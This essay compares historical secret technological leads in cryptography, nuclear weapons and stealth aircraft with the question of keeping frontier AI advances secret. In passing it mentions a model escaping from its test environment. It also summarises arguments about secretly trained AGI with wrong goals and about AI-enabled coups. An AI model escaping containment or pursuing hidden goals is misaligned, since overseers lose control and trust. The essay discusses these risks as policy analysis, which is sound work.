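James Ellis of GCHQ assumed, like everyone else, that secrecy required a shared key. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, credits a wartime Bell Telephone report with changing his mind. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient, who had made it, could subtract it. Secrecy without a shared key was therefore possible if the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether this could work for ordinary enciphered messages,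 and found a proof within minutes. His internal report of January 1970 showed that such a system could exist, but it relied on look-up tables far too large to build. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to Bob leaving open padlocks at the post office. Anyone can snap one shut on a box, but only Bob has the key.

GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers looked for a practical version for three years and found nothing. Then Clifford Cocks joined the agency. Within six weeks a colleague had described the problem to him and he had worked out a solution, most of it at home in one evening, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. He used the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers and very hard to recover them from the product. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, has the recipient choose two primes, P and Q, and openly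 send their product, N. The sender turns a message M, written as a number, into

C = the remainder when M^N is divided by N

Only someone who knows P and Q can work out the power that turns C back into M. With the small primes 5 and 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. Raising 18 to the power 11 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Anyone can factor 35, but nobody has a practical way to factor a product of primes that are hundreds of digits long.

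Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, had a different method by January 1974 and a simpler one that autumn. In the simpler method, two people openly agree on a number x and a large number q, and do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by q. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a, and the other picks a secret number b and sends x^b. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, which gives them both x^(ab) to use as a key. An eavesdropper who saw only x^a and x^b has no practical way to calculate it.

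By then people outside GCHQ had started on the same problem. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* gives the dates. Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a way of agreeing keys in public for a course project in the autumn of 1974. Whitfield Diffie conceived of public-key encryption in May 1975, and his collaborator Martin Hellman found the key exchange in May 1976. Diffie presented it at a conference that June, two months before Williamson finally wrote up the same scheme inside GCHQ. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman produced the RSA algorithm, of which Cocks's method is a special case. Ellis had been ahead by about six and a half years, and Cocks by less than three and a half.

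GCHQ gained almost nothing from being first. Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency seriously considered using the method but decided, rightly in his view, that it was too expensive. The aim was to save money on keys, and in the 1970s the method would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. The public inventors also had to wait for commercial products, which *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) dates to about 1985.

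The mathematicians also doubted that the method was safe. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, admits that "I have come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that there was no shortcut. He wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, but as Campbell (1999) points out in *Going to war over prime numbers*, he could not ask the world's experts as an academic could have. The public cryptographers had no proof either, but they attacked each other's schemes and broke some of them. In 1982, for example, Shamir broke a scheme that Merkle and Hellman had published in 1978.

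Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood what it had. An army passes keys down a chain of command and rarely needs to talk privately to strangers, whereas much of commerce is between strangers. His argument is a little unfair, because he writes that the British did not see the idea as a way to manage keys, while Ellis and Cocks both say they started from that problem. He is more convincing about digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message. A colleague's interest in buying and selling through home terminals led Diffie to digital signatures, and such trade was of little concern to GCHQ.

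Secrecy also kept the idea from people on the same side. GCHQ shared it with allied agencies, but Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms treaties first read about it in Scientific American. He started work immediately, and by 1986 the RSA algorithm was running in American monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

Public-key encryption had little value while GCHQ kept it secret. It is meant to be safe even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Ellis wrote that cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it, which is true of codebreaking but not of public-key encryption.

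The agency did not admit its discovery until December 1997, when Cocks was due to give a public talk on related work and his employers expected awkward questions. Historians complained that they had been given only electronic versions of the old papers, which someone could have altered. In the speech *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016), Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, announced that he was publishing facsimiles of Ellis's two papers from 1970 and conceded that the agency had not been "instinctively keen" to share with academics.

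### Differential cryptanalysis

In 1973 and 1974 the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for proposals for a public encryption standard. It also asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates, the Senate Intelligence Committee later reported. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977.

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. Each round combines half of the block with some bits of the key and feeds the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. An attacker who tries to follow a message through the rounds soon loses track, because each round mixes in bits of the unknown key.

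Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following the difference between two messages. DES combines the message with the key by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are the two inputs and k is the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the key has dropped out. The S-boxes then do something an attacker can exploit, which is to turn some differences into others more often than chance would. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example. When two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences ever occur, and one of them occurs a quarter of the time. The attacker chooses a starting difference, predicts the likeliest difference after each round, and gets the target to encipher a great many pairs of messages. The pairs that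 end with the predicted difference give away information about the key.

The IBM team, which included Don Coppersmith, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They designed the S-boxes to resist it. They required that two inputs differing in one bit produce outputs differing in at least two, so that differences spread to more S-boxes in later rounds. They also required that no input difference lead to any particular output difference more than a quarter of the time. The best pattern still open to an attacker has a 35 in 8,192 chance, about 1 in 234, of holding for two rounds. The attacker needs it to hold for twelve, which has a chance of 1 in 234^6, or roughly one in 160 trillion. The full attack is impractical because it needs about that many messages, all chosen by the attacker and enciphered on the target's own machine.

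IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, the company accepted that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage. Coppersmith does not say when the NSA discovered the attack, but the agency must have understood it by the time of those discussions. The NSA may also have done more of the design than Coppersmith's account suggests. In 2011 the NSA's Dickie George told a security conference, "We had to change the S-boxes" (quoted in Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011).

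The S-boxes were public, so anyone could search them for traces of the secret. In 1976 Hellman, Merkle, Diffie and others at Stanford worked out several of the design rules from the S-boxes alone. They could tell that someone had chosen the S-boxes carefully, but not why, and many people suspected a trapdoor. The choice actually made the cipher stronger. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, showed that DES with random S-boxes is very easy to break. Even reordering the eight S-boxes can cut the number of messages needed to break the cipher by a factor of about 500.

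The tables also reflect what the designers did not know. Mitsuru Matsui devised linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that needs less text, shortly before Coppersmith's article appeared. Coppersmith describes a design rule that would have protected better against this attack and says that, as far as he remembers, IBM did not use the rule.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on differential cryptanalysis in 1988. Others were close to the same method. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas that year against FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before several papers by Biham and Shamir. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. The secret lead had lasted about sixteen years. The NSA has not made public what it read with the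 technique, if anything, but it had good opportunities by the end, since the attack breaks the eight-round version of FEAL with about 128 chosen messages.

In 1974 Diffie suspected that the government would not standardise a cipher it could not break, and he began to wonder how someone might build in a trapdoor. According to van Oorschot, Diffie credits this line of thought with inspiring public-key cryptography, a consequence of the secrecy about DES that the NSA cannot have wanted.

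### The atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted a little over four years. The secret of how to build the bomb had largely leaked before the American test.

Physicists around the world had known since early 1939 that uranium atoms could split and release energy, and many saw that a bomb might be possible. In 1940 American physicists began holding back papers on the subject. That same year Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, reported a discovery about uranium in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how others had responded, and found nothing. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Because so many people had been publishing on it before, Flerov concluded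 from the sudden silence that the Americans were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet spies in London had obtained British findings on the feasibility of a bomb, which were far better evidence than his letter. Stalin's government approved a small programme in September 1942.

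Spies helped to shorten the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and communist, and Ted Hall, who offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19, worked on the American project and independently passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Because their accounts agreed, Soviet officials could be fairly sure that the design was genuine, and they copied it for their first test. Spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material in all, and most of these spies acted more out of conviction than for money.

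Historians usually estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, and even with the documents they still needed uranium mines and reactors, which took years to build. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. But the ore the Soviets had was good enough to make plutonium, and the spies had told them that a plutonium bomb would work.

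The American government gave away some of the secret itself. Within a week of bombing Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped that a single approved account would limit uncontrolled disclosures. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. By then they also knew the most useful fact, that a bomb could work.

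It is hard to say how much the monopoly was worth after 1945. It did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

### Stealth aircraft

Radar sends out radio waves and detects the echo. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating reflect very little of the signal back to the radar. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's reflection, so small cuts in reflection achieve little. Cutting the reflection by a factor of 16 only halves the range, but cutting it by a factor of 10,000 reduces the range to a tenth, so a radar that would normally detect a fighter at 200 kilometres detects it at 20.

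Some of the theory came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who published a method in 1962 for calculating how edges scatter radio waves. The Soviet authorities saw no military use for it and let him publish it openly. The US Air Force had an English translation by 1971, and Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, used the method in a computer program that predicted how a shape made of flat panels would reflect radar. Lockheed's small test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977.

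Defense Secretary Harold Brown acknowledged stealth technology in August 1980, after press leaks. The F-117, the aircraft developed from it, stayed secret for another eight years. It entered service in 1983 at a remote base in Nevada, and the Air Force flew it only at night. Two pilots died in crashes in 1986 and 1987, and flying only at night made it hard to train with other units. In November 1988 the Pentagon admitted that the aircraft existed and released one blurry photograph.

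Revealing the secret did little to shorten the lead. The F-117 flew its best-known missions in January 1991, when it bombed Baghdad. A Serbian missile crew shot one down in 1999 with an old Soviet system, but Russia and China did not fly stealth fighters of their own until 2010 and 2011. By then they had known for three decades that stealth was possible, and Ufimtsev's equations had been in Soviet libraries even longer, but they still had to develop the materials, the manufacturing methods and the rest of the aircraft.

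### What ended the leads, and what ended only the secrets

Independent rediscovery ended both cryptographic leads. Better security at GCHQ and the NSA could not have prevented it, because the rediscoverers took nothing from the agencies' files.

Espionage shortened the American atomic lead, and the holder of a lead may not notice when this happens. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from old Soviet cables only in 1949, the year of the Soviet test, and until then the American government thought it had more time than it did.

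Defection is more visible, because defectors usually disappear and often talk. In September 1960 two NSA mathematicians, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, told a press conference in Moscow that the United States was reading the secret messages of more than forty countries. Yet many governments kept buying Crypto AG's machines for decades because they had nothing better.

Using a capability can also expose it. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb in a day, whereas the Allies decrypted Enigma messages for years without revealing that they had broken the cipher. How quickly use exposes a capability depends on whether the victims can tell what was used against them.

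Governments ended the secrecy of the F-117 and of GCHQ's discovery by deliberately disclosing them, in both cases when there was little left to protect. Because officials choose when to disclose, disclosure tends to come late, and a long official silence is weak evidence that the lead still exists.

### The secrets that never came out

We can count only the secrets that came out, so averages from known cases may be badly off. Suppose that many governments started secret programmes fifty years ago, each with a 2% chance of exposure every year. The secrets would last fifty years on average, but only about 64% of them would have come out by now, after about 21 years on average. A historian who studied only the known cases would underestimate the average lifetime by more than half.

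There may also be a bias in the other direction, because few people write books about a lead that a rival matched after six months. The four cases here are famous, and they are too few to support an average.

Even the known cases are not fully documented. When Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known about their attack since 1974, they asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of. He refused to say. Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Campbell notes that nobody has substantiated this. If it is true, both GCHQ and the NSA discovered public-key methods in secret, and the NSA's discovery is still undocumented.

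### What made a lead last, and how frontier AI compares

Governments can keep a secret more easily when few people know it. A handful of mathematicians knew about GCHQ's discovery at first, and the IBM team had about ten members plus some consultants, while the atomic project employed more than 100,000 people. Secrecy is also easier when there is little for outsiders to see. A mathematical idea needs no factory, but aircraft need runways and sometimes crash in public view.

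These two features mainly protect the secret. The lead depends much more on whether public researchers are working on the same problem. GCHQ's work on Cocks's method involved few people and left almost no footprint, but its lead lasted less than three and a half years because Merkle and Diffie were already working on the problem. The lead in differential cryptanalysis had the same advantages and lasted about sixteen years, because there was little public research on ciphers in the 1970s and outsiders didn't find a general way of attacking ciphers like DES until the late 1980s. Stealth involved thousands of people and left a large footprint, but its lead lasted the longest because the technology was so hard to copy.

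A secret lead in frontier AI would be hard to keep, mainly because companies and universities in several countries work on the same problems with similar methods, and many of them publish. If a government agency finds a better way to train a model, it should expect someone else to find it too, probably sooner than anyone rediscovered differential cryptanalysis. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide because it takes so many chips, buildings and so much electricity, and the companies that do it employ thousands of people who can change jobs.

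The use of a model is easier to hide. An agency could run a finished model on a modest number of chips and tell only a few dozen people what it was for. It could also work on problems that outsiders cannot study because they lack the data, for instance by training a model on intercepted messages or connecting it to a private list of software flaws. A secret lead in how a model is used could last much longer than a lead in the underlying model.

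Ease of copying is the feature hardest to judge for AI. Building a frontier model from scratch is slow and expensive, which should protect a lead as it did with stealth. But stolen weights are ready to run, whereas Soviet engineers who had the stolen bomb design still had to mine uranium and build reactors.

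## Deciding whether an AI advance should be kept secret

People who want to keep an AI advance secret mostly want to stop rivals from stealing or copying it. They also worry about what criminals would do with it, and some want a government to hold it in reserve for a crisis. Their opponents think a small group working in secret will make worse decisions about a dangerous technology, and might use it to take power. A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still publish what the model can do, though both sides often argue as if secrecy were all or nothing.

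### Theft, misuse and reserves

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument about theft in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him from a team working on how to control very capable AI. He predicted that AI would be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. He thought China would try to steal such a system and that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought.

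Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both the weights and the methods used to train them. The weights of a 2024 model would soon be out of date, so stealing them mattered little, but the weights of a model that could do AI research would let a thief catch up almost immediately. The methods were already worth stealing. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a rival who learns it gains about as much as from buying ten times as many chips. He also argued that secrecy helps safety, because a country with a two-year lead can use some of that time to make a system safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet, strict vetting of staff and eventually a government project to build the most advanced systems.

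The argument for keeping weights secret has held up well, and President Trump's June 2026 directive told agencies to guard frontier models against foreign adversaries. The argument for keeping methods secret is weaker. Researchers elsewhere may discover the same method independently, as they did with public-key cryptography, and until then secrecy stops friendly researchers from improving it.

When the worry is misuse, secrecy protects the public. An attacker needs only one working method, but defenders have to update every vulnerable system, which can take a long time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to encryption that a quantum computer could not break. Anyone who published a practical attack on the older encryption today would be helping attackers for years. The NSA says adversaries are already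 collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so the attack would also expose some messages that people have already sent.

A government may also want to keep an AI capability secret so that it can use it in a crisis. A model that can break into an enemy's air defence network is most useful if the enemy has never had a reason to fix the network's vulnerabilities. But a secret capability cannot deter anyone from starting the crisis.

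### When it pays to reveal a weapon

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied this trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). A state that reveals a clandestine military capability in peacetime can deter its rival or bargain from a stronger position. But the rival can then start work on a countermeasure, and the capability may no longer work in a war. Green and Long argue that the choice depends on how unique the capability is and how well the rival could respond. A state with several ways of doing the same thing can reveal one and still rely on the others, but it should hide a capability that it could not replace and the rival could easily counter.

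How much deterrence is needed to justify revealing a capability depends on how well a rival could counter it. As an invented example, suppose a capability would be worth 100 in a war and the chance of war is 10%, so its expected value is 10. If the rival's countermeasure would remove 80% of that value, revealing the capability would lose 8, and the deterrence gained would have to be worth more than that. If the countermeasure would remove only 20%, deterrence worth more than 2 would be enough.

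Late in the Cold War, the United States revealed some of its military plans and concealed others. In the 1980s the US Navy said publicly that in a war it would hunt Soviet missile submarines, and it practised doing so in northern waters. The Soviet navy would have needed years to make its submarines much quieter. The United States kept secret its plans to disrupt Soviet military communications, which the Soviet Union could have protected by changing equipment and procedures. Jeffrey Carney, an American airman spying for East Germany, gave away some of those plans.

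For AI, the theory suggests treating a general ability differently from its particular products. A rival that learns of a flaw in its software can fix it, perhaps within days. It can do much less if it learns only that another country has a model that finds such flaws quickly. A government could therefore announce the model but keep the flaws secret. But the rival may not believe the announcement, and the most convincing proof would be to use one of the flaws, which the rival would then fix.

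### Secrecy and radical research

Secrecy may also help people invent things. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky 2024) asks why secretive agencies such as the CIA have produced radical inventions when most research finds that openness makes organisations more innovative. It points to secrecy inside the agency, particularly what researchers can hide from their managers.

In their model, a researcher has a risky idea that needs a pilot study. Whoever authorises the study pays a political cost, k, and whoever approves the finished project pays another, c. The other person pays only a small share, x, of each cost. In an open organisation the researcher has to ask permission, and the manager agrees only if

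λ × (v − c) > k

where λ is the chance that the study will persuade the manager to go ahead, and v is the expected value of the project if it does. In a secret organisation the researcher can simply run the study, and will do so if

λ × (v − xc) > k

The only difference is that the researcher expects to bear xc for the finished project instead of c, because the manager will approve it and take most of the blame.

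Suppose, again with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, v is 10, c is 6, k is 1 and x is 0.1. The manager expects a gain of 0.8 at a cost of 1 and would refuse the project. The researcher wants the same things and has the same costs, but expects a gain of 1.88 and goes ahead. The manager is also better off not knowing. If the research stays secret, the manager's expected gain is 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7, but a manager who found out would have to stop it and get nothing. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that managers will not monitor such research even when monitoring is free and perfect.

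Joseph and Poznansky's successful example is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. President Eisenhower approved it in 1958, and the CIA and the Air Force hid it behind a supposedly scientific programme called Discoverer. The first dozen or so launches all failed in some way. In August 1960 a capsule brought back film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 spy plane flights combined. Joseph and Poznansky think the project might never have got that far without internal secrecy. A programme that had failed a dozen times in public would have been hard to defend.

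Their other main example is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a way to control people's minds, which began in 1953. CIA officers gave people LSD and other drugs without their consent. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window in November 1953, days after officers had put LSD in his drink. The research produced no reliable method of mind control. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the files destroyed, and the public learned of the programme only from investigations in the following years.

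The same arrangement produced both programmes, so nobody could limit it to good ideas. The only downside the model includes is the punishment officials expect for themselves, so harm to someone like Olson counts only as far as an official expects to be punished for it. Secrecy makes punishment less likely, so a project can look worthwhile to everyone who knows about it and still do more harm than good.

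For AI, the argument is strongest inside government, where officials fear accusations of waste. It is weaker for the companies that do most frontier research, because their investors already reward risky projects. It also justifies secrecy mainly during the pilot study. CORONA needed internal secrecy most when it was an unpromising idea, whereas current debates about AI are mostly about systems that already work.

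### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against secrecy in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it, and expected a company with AGI to hide it for longer while using it to build better systems.

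Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was safe, and an even smaller group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. This smaller group would also have to decide matters such as whether the system should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed. They would avoid asking many outside experts, because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that has the wrong goals while the people in charge believe it has the right ones. He also expects the company to bring in the president early, so that the White House would treat an employee who later went public as a traitor.

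One reply is that the number of reviewers matters less than their quality. A government could give security clearances and full access to fifty good outside specialists, who might be more useful than thousands of strangers with limited access. That would answer part of the objection, but only if the government did it and the specialists were free to report bad news to someone other than the people who hired them. Kokotajlo wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to the models a company uses internally. He also wants companies to publish their best internal test results and their reasons for thinking their systems are safe, but he would keep the weights secret.

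The more serious objection to disclosure is that it helps competitors. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear, and that China's government will probably find out anyway. He points out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

History offers some evidence for each side. The Soviet Union had spies in the bomb project, but Soviet engineers also got real help from the published Smyth Report. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason through problems at length, without publishing its method or showing the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed a similar model about ten weeks later and published a detailed method in January 2025. DeepSeek may have learned from the announcement what to aim for, but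 it had probably started already, because ten weeks is so little time.

The expected loss from an announcement is roughly the time it would save an uninformed rival multiplied by the chance that the rival is still uninformed. If an announcement would save six months, and there is a 70% chance that the rival's spies have already reported the news, the expected loss is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 months. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is over the chance that the rival is uninformed. Kokotajlo thinks that chance is small for a major rival, and he may well be right about China. A smaller country or a criminal group is much less likely to have a spy inside the company, so it would learn more from an announcement, although it is also less able to use what it learns to build a frontier model.

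Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worry about power as well as safety. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a company that uses its best models to speed up its own research and pulls further and further ahead. If it did this in secret, governments might not notice how much power it had until it was too late to do much about it. Outsiders can see a company raising money, selling products and buying electricity and chips, which is the best reply to this worry. But a company could sell last year's model and keep the new one for itself, and outsiders couldn't tell from its electricity use what the new one could do.

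*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes how a secret lead in AI could end in a coup. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems could do much of their work instead. One danger the report discusses is that a few leaders might have exclusive access to AI for planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons, so that nobody else could understand what they were doing or resist it.

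Davidson and his colleagues would largely accept that giving everyone a model that can plan a coup or attack a power station is worse than giving it to a few officials. They propose sharing the dangerous capabilities among several institutions that can check one another, not with the public. A legislature or a court could have the same AI help as the executive without anyone publishing the model's weights. They object to one group holding the capability alone. A government could address that objection and still keep the capability secret from foreign rivals, as long as it did not use secrecy as a reason to shut out the other institutions.

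### A model of a race

The effect of disclosure on a race is hard to judge by intuition, and a simple model gives a surprising answer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Taking precautions slows a team down, so its score is

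c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it does not, there is a disaster for everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams, A and B, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. Suppose A draws a capability of 1.5 and B draws 1.2. What happens depends on what they know:

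- **Both capabilities are public.** A knows that it leads by 0.3. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, B could win by choosing anything below 0.5, and would do so because losing is worth nothing to it. A has to cut its safety to 0.3, at which point B cannot get ahead even by dropping every precaution. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best strategy in this case is to set s at half of c. A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
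- **Neither team knows even its own capability.** Both choose full safety, because a small cut would improve their chance of winning by too little to be worth the added danger. There is no disaster.

A and B happen to be close in capability. Averaged over every pair of capabilities the two teams might draw, the chance of disaster is about 42% if the capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows either one. More teams or more enmity between them generally increase the danger.

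In the model, danger does not always rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, although the paper's abstract says it does. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the same calculation gives a 67% risk when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, but a real laboratory has at least some idea of how good its AI systems are. The realistic comparison is therefore between private and public knowledge, and private knowledge is not always safer in the model.

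Later models qualify the result further. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models a race in which a team with a small lead sometimes loses. It found that revealing capabilities leads teams to cut their precautions if they discover they are close, but lets them take more if they discover they are far apart. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how decisive a small lead is. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds. Whether careless developers come out ahead then depends on how long the race lasts and how likely carelessness is to set them back.

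None of this settles the argument with Kokotajlo, because the teams in the modeled races learn only how capable their rivals are. He expects openness to help mainly by letting outsiders find faults in a team's AI and tell the team how to fix them, which never happens in these models. The models are a reason to be careful about announcing a narrow lead, but not a reason to hide safety research. Sharing that research would let every team take more precautions without slowing down as much.

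### Five things to decide separately

A government or company with an AI advance can choose separately whether to hide the weights, the methods, the existence of the capability, the test results and the rules for its use.

| What could be secret | For secrecy | For publication |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy works at once, and its new owner can remove the safeguards. | Outsiders can study the model fully, and no single company or government controls it. |
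| Methods | Rivals save years of work, and attackers can use a method before defenders are ready. | Other researchers find mistakes and improve the method. Rivals may soon find it anyway. |
| Existence of a capability | Rivals learn that it is possible, and targets start to defend themselves. | It may deter rivals. Defenders can prepare, and overseers know what to ask about. |
| Test results and incidents | Details of a failure can show attackers how to cause it again. | Other developers can avoid the same failure, and buyers can judge the system. |
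| Governing rules | A precise threshold can reveal what a model can do or help people stay just under it. | Courts, legislators and staff can tell when someone breaks the rules. |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of the most capable models. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree about almost everything else on this question, but both would keep the weights secret. The case is weakest for the rules governing AI, because a government can publish who must approve an AI-assisted cyberattack without revealing anything about the attack. It can put sensitive numbers, such as the classified American threshold for cyber capability, in a classified annex.

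Information about test results and incidents usually needs to be split into what to share and what to keep secret. Every other developer benefits from knowing that a model escaped from its test environment, but the exact commands it used would mainly help someone who wants to make it happen again. Software companies already handle security flaws in this way, telling the maker first, allowing time for a repair and then publishing.

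Deciding whether to keep a method secret is harder, because it depends on who relies on what the method attacks and how soon someone else will discover the method. In 2026, AI systems produced several attacks on encryption, and the systems' developers made different decisions about whether to keep the attacks secret.

### DeepMind's attack on 1024-bit RSA

On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA encryption with 1,024-bit keys. Modern systems almost always use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which DeepMind said remained secure. Researchers like to experiment on 1,024-bit keys because few people still depend on them, as WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains.

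One weakness concerns digital signatures, such as those on software updates. Before signing a message, many systems add fixed data, called padding, to bring it to a standard length and make forgery harder. DeepMind found that padding gives no extra protection if an attacker can choose about half or more of the padded message. The attacker gets the signing device to sign about four billion chosen messages, then uses the results to forge a signature on a new one without learning the key.

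The agents tested the attack on a simulated device that used a key another group had attacked in September. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Forging one signature took the equivalent of 391 years of work by a single processor core, compared with 1,380 in the earlier experiment. Most of this reduction came from better code and organisation. The calculation ran on up to 300,000 cores and took 3.2 days. Factoring the key directly would take at least half a million core-years.

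DeepMind's larger numbers are estimates. It calculated that a new method would be about 1,600 times better than the previous one when the attacker controls only 32 bytes of the block, but it has not run the method on keys of a realistic size. The other weakness would make it easier to factor many keys in bulk. After one large preparatory calculation, which takes about as much computation as breaking a single key, each further key would need about a thirtieth of the computation it did before. Nobody has yet implemented that algorithm.

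DeepMind published the attack's methods, test results and limits in two technical papers, which also revealed that its agents could do serious codebreaking research. Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Emmanuel Thomé of the French institute Inria worked on the project, so outside experts knew about the work before the announcement. Neither Antipov nor WATTBA reports that DeepMind held back any part of the methods or warned the makers of signing devices in advance. However, Google keeps the weights of its leading models private.

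This was a sensible choice. American standards have long barred people from making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, although they still allow them to check old ones. An attacker would also need billions of signatures from the target's device and a great deal of computing power. Other cryptographers can now check the 1,600-fold estimate and see whether the ideas extend to longer keys. The most valuable thing rivals could learn from DeepMind was probably that such research now works, but they almost certainly knew this already, because Anthropic's model Claude had helped to factor an 896-bit RSA key in September.

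### When people still use the encryption

Anthropic had made the same choice in July, when one of its researchers used a model called Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack halves the effective key length, which makes HAWK far easier to break because the work needed grows exponentially with key length. Anthropic published full technical details and working demonstration code. HAWK was still a candidate in a standards competition, which is meant to find such faults before anyone relies on the winner.

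On 5 December that year, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected systems and will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

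In terms of the table, the companies revealed that the capability existed but hid the methods. IBM and the NSA hid both for about sixteen years in the case of differential cryptanalysis. People who know that a weakness exists have a reason to replace old encryption, and they have time to do so while the method stays secret.

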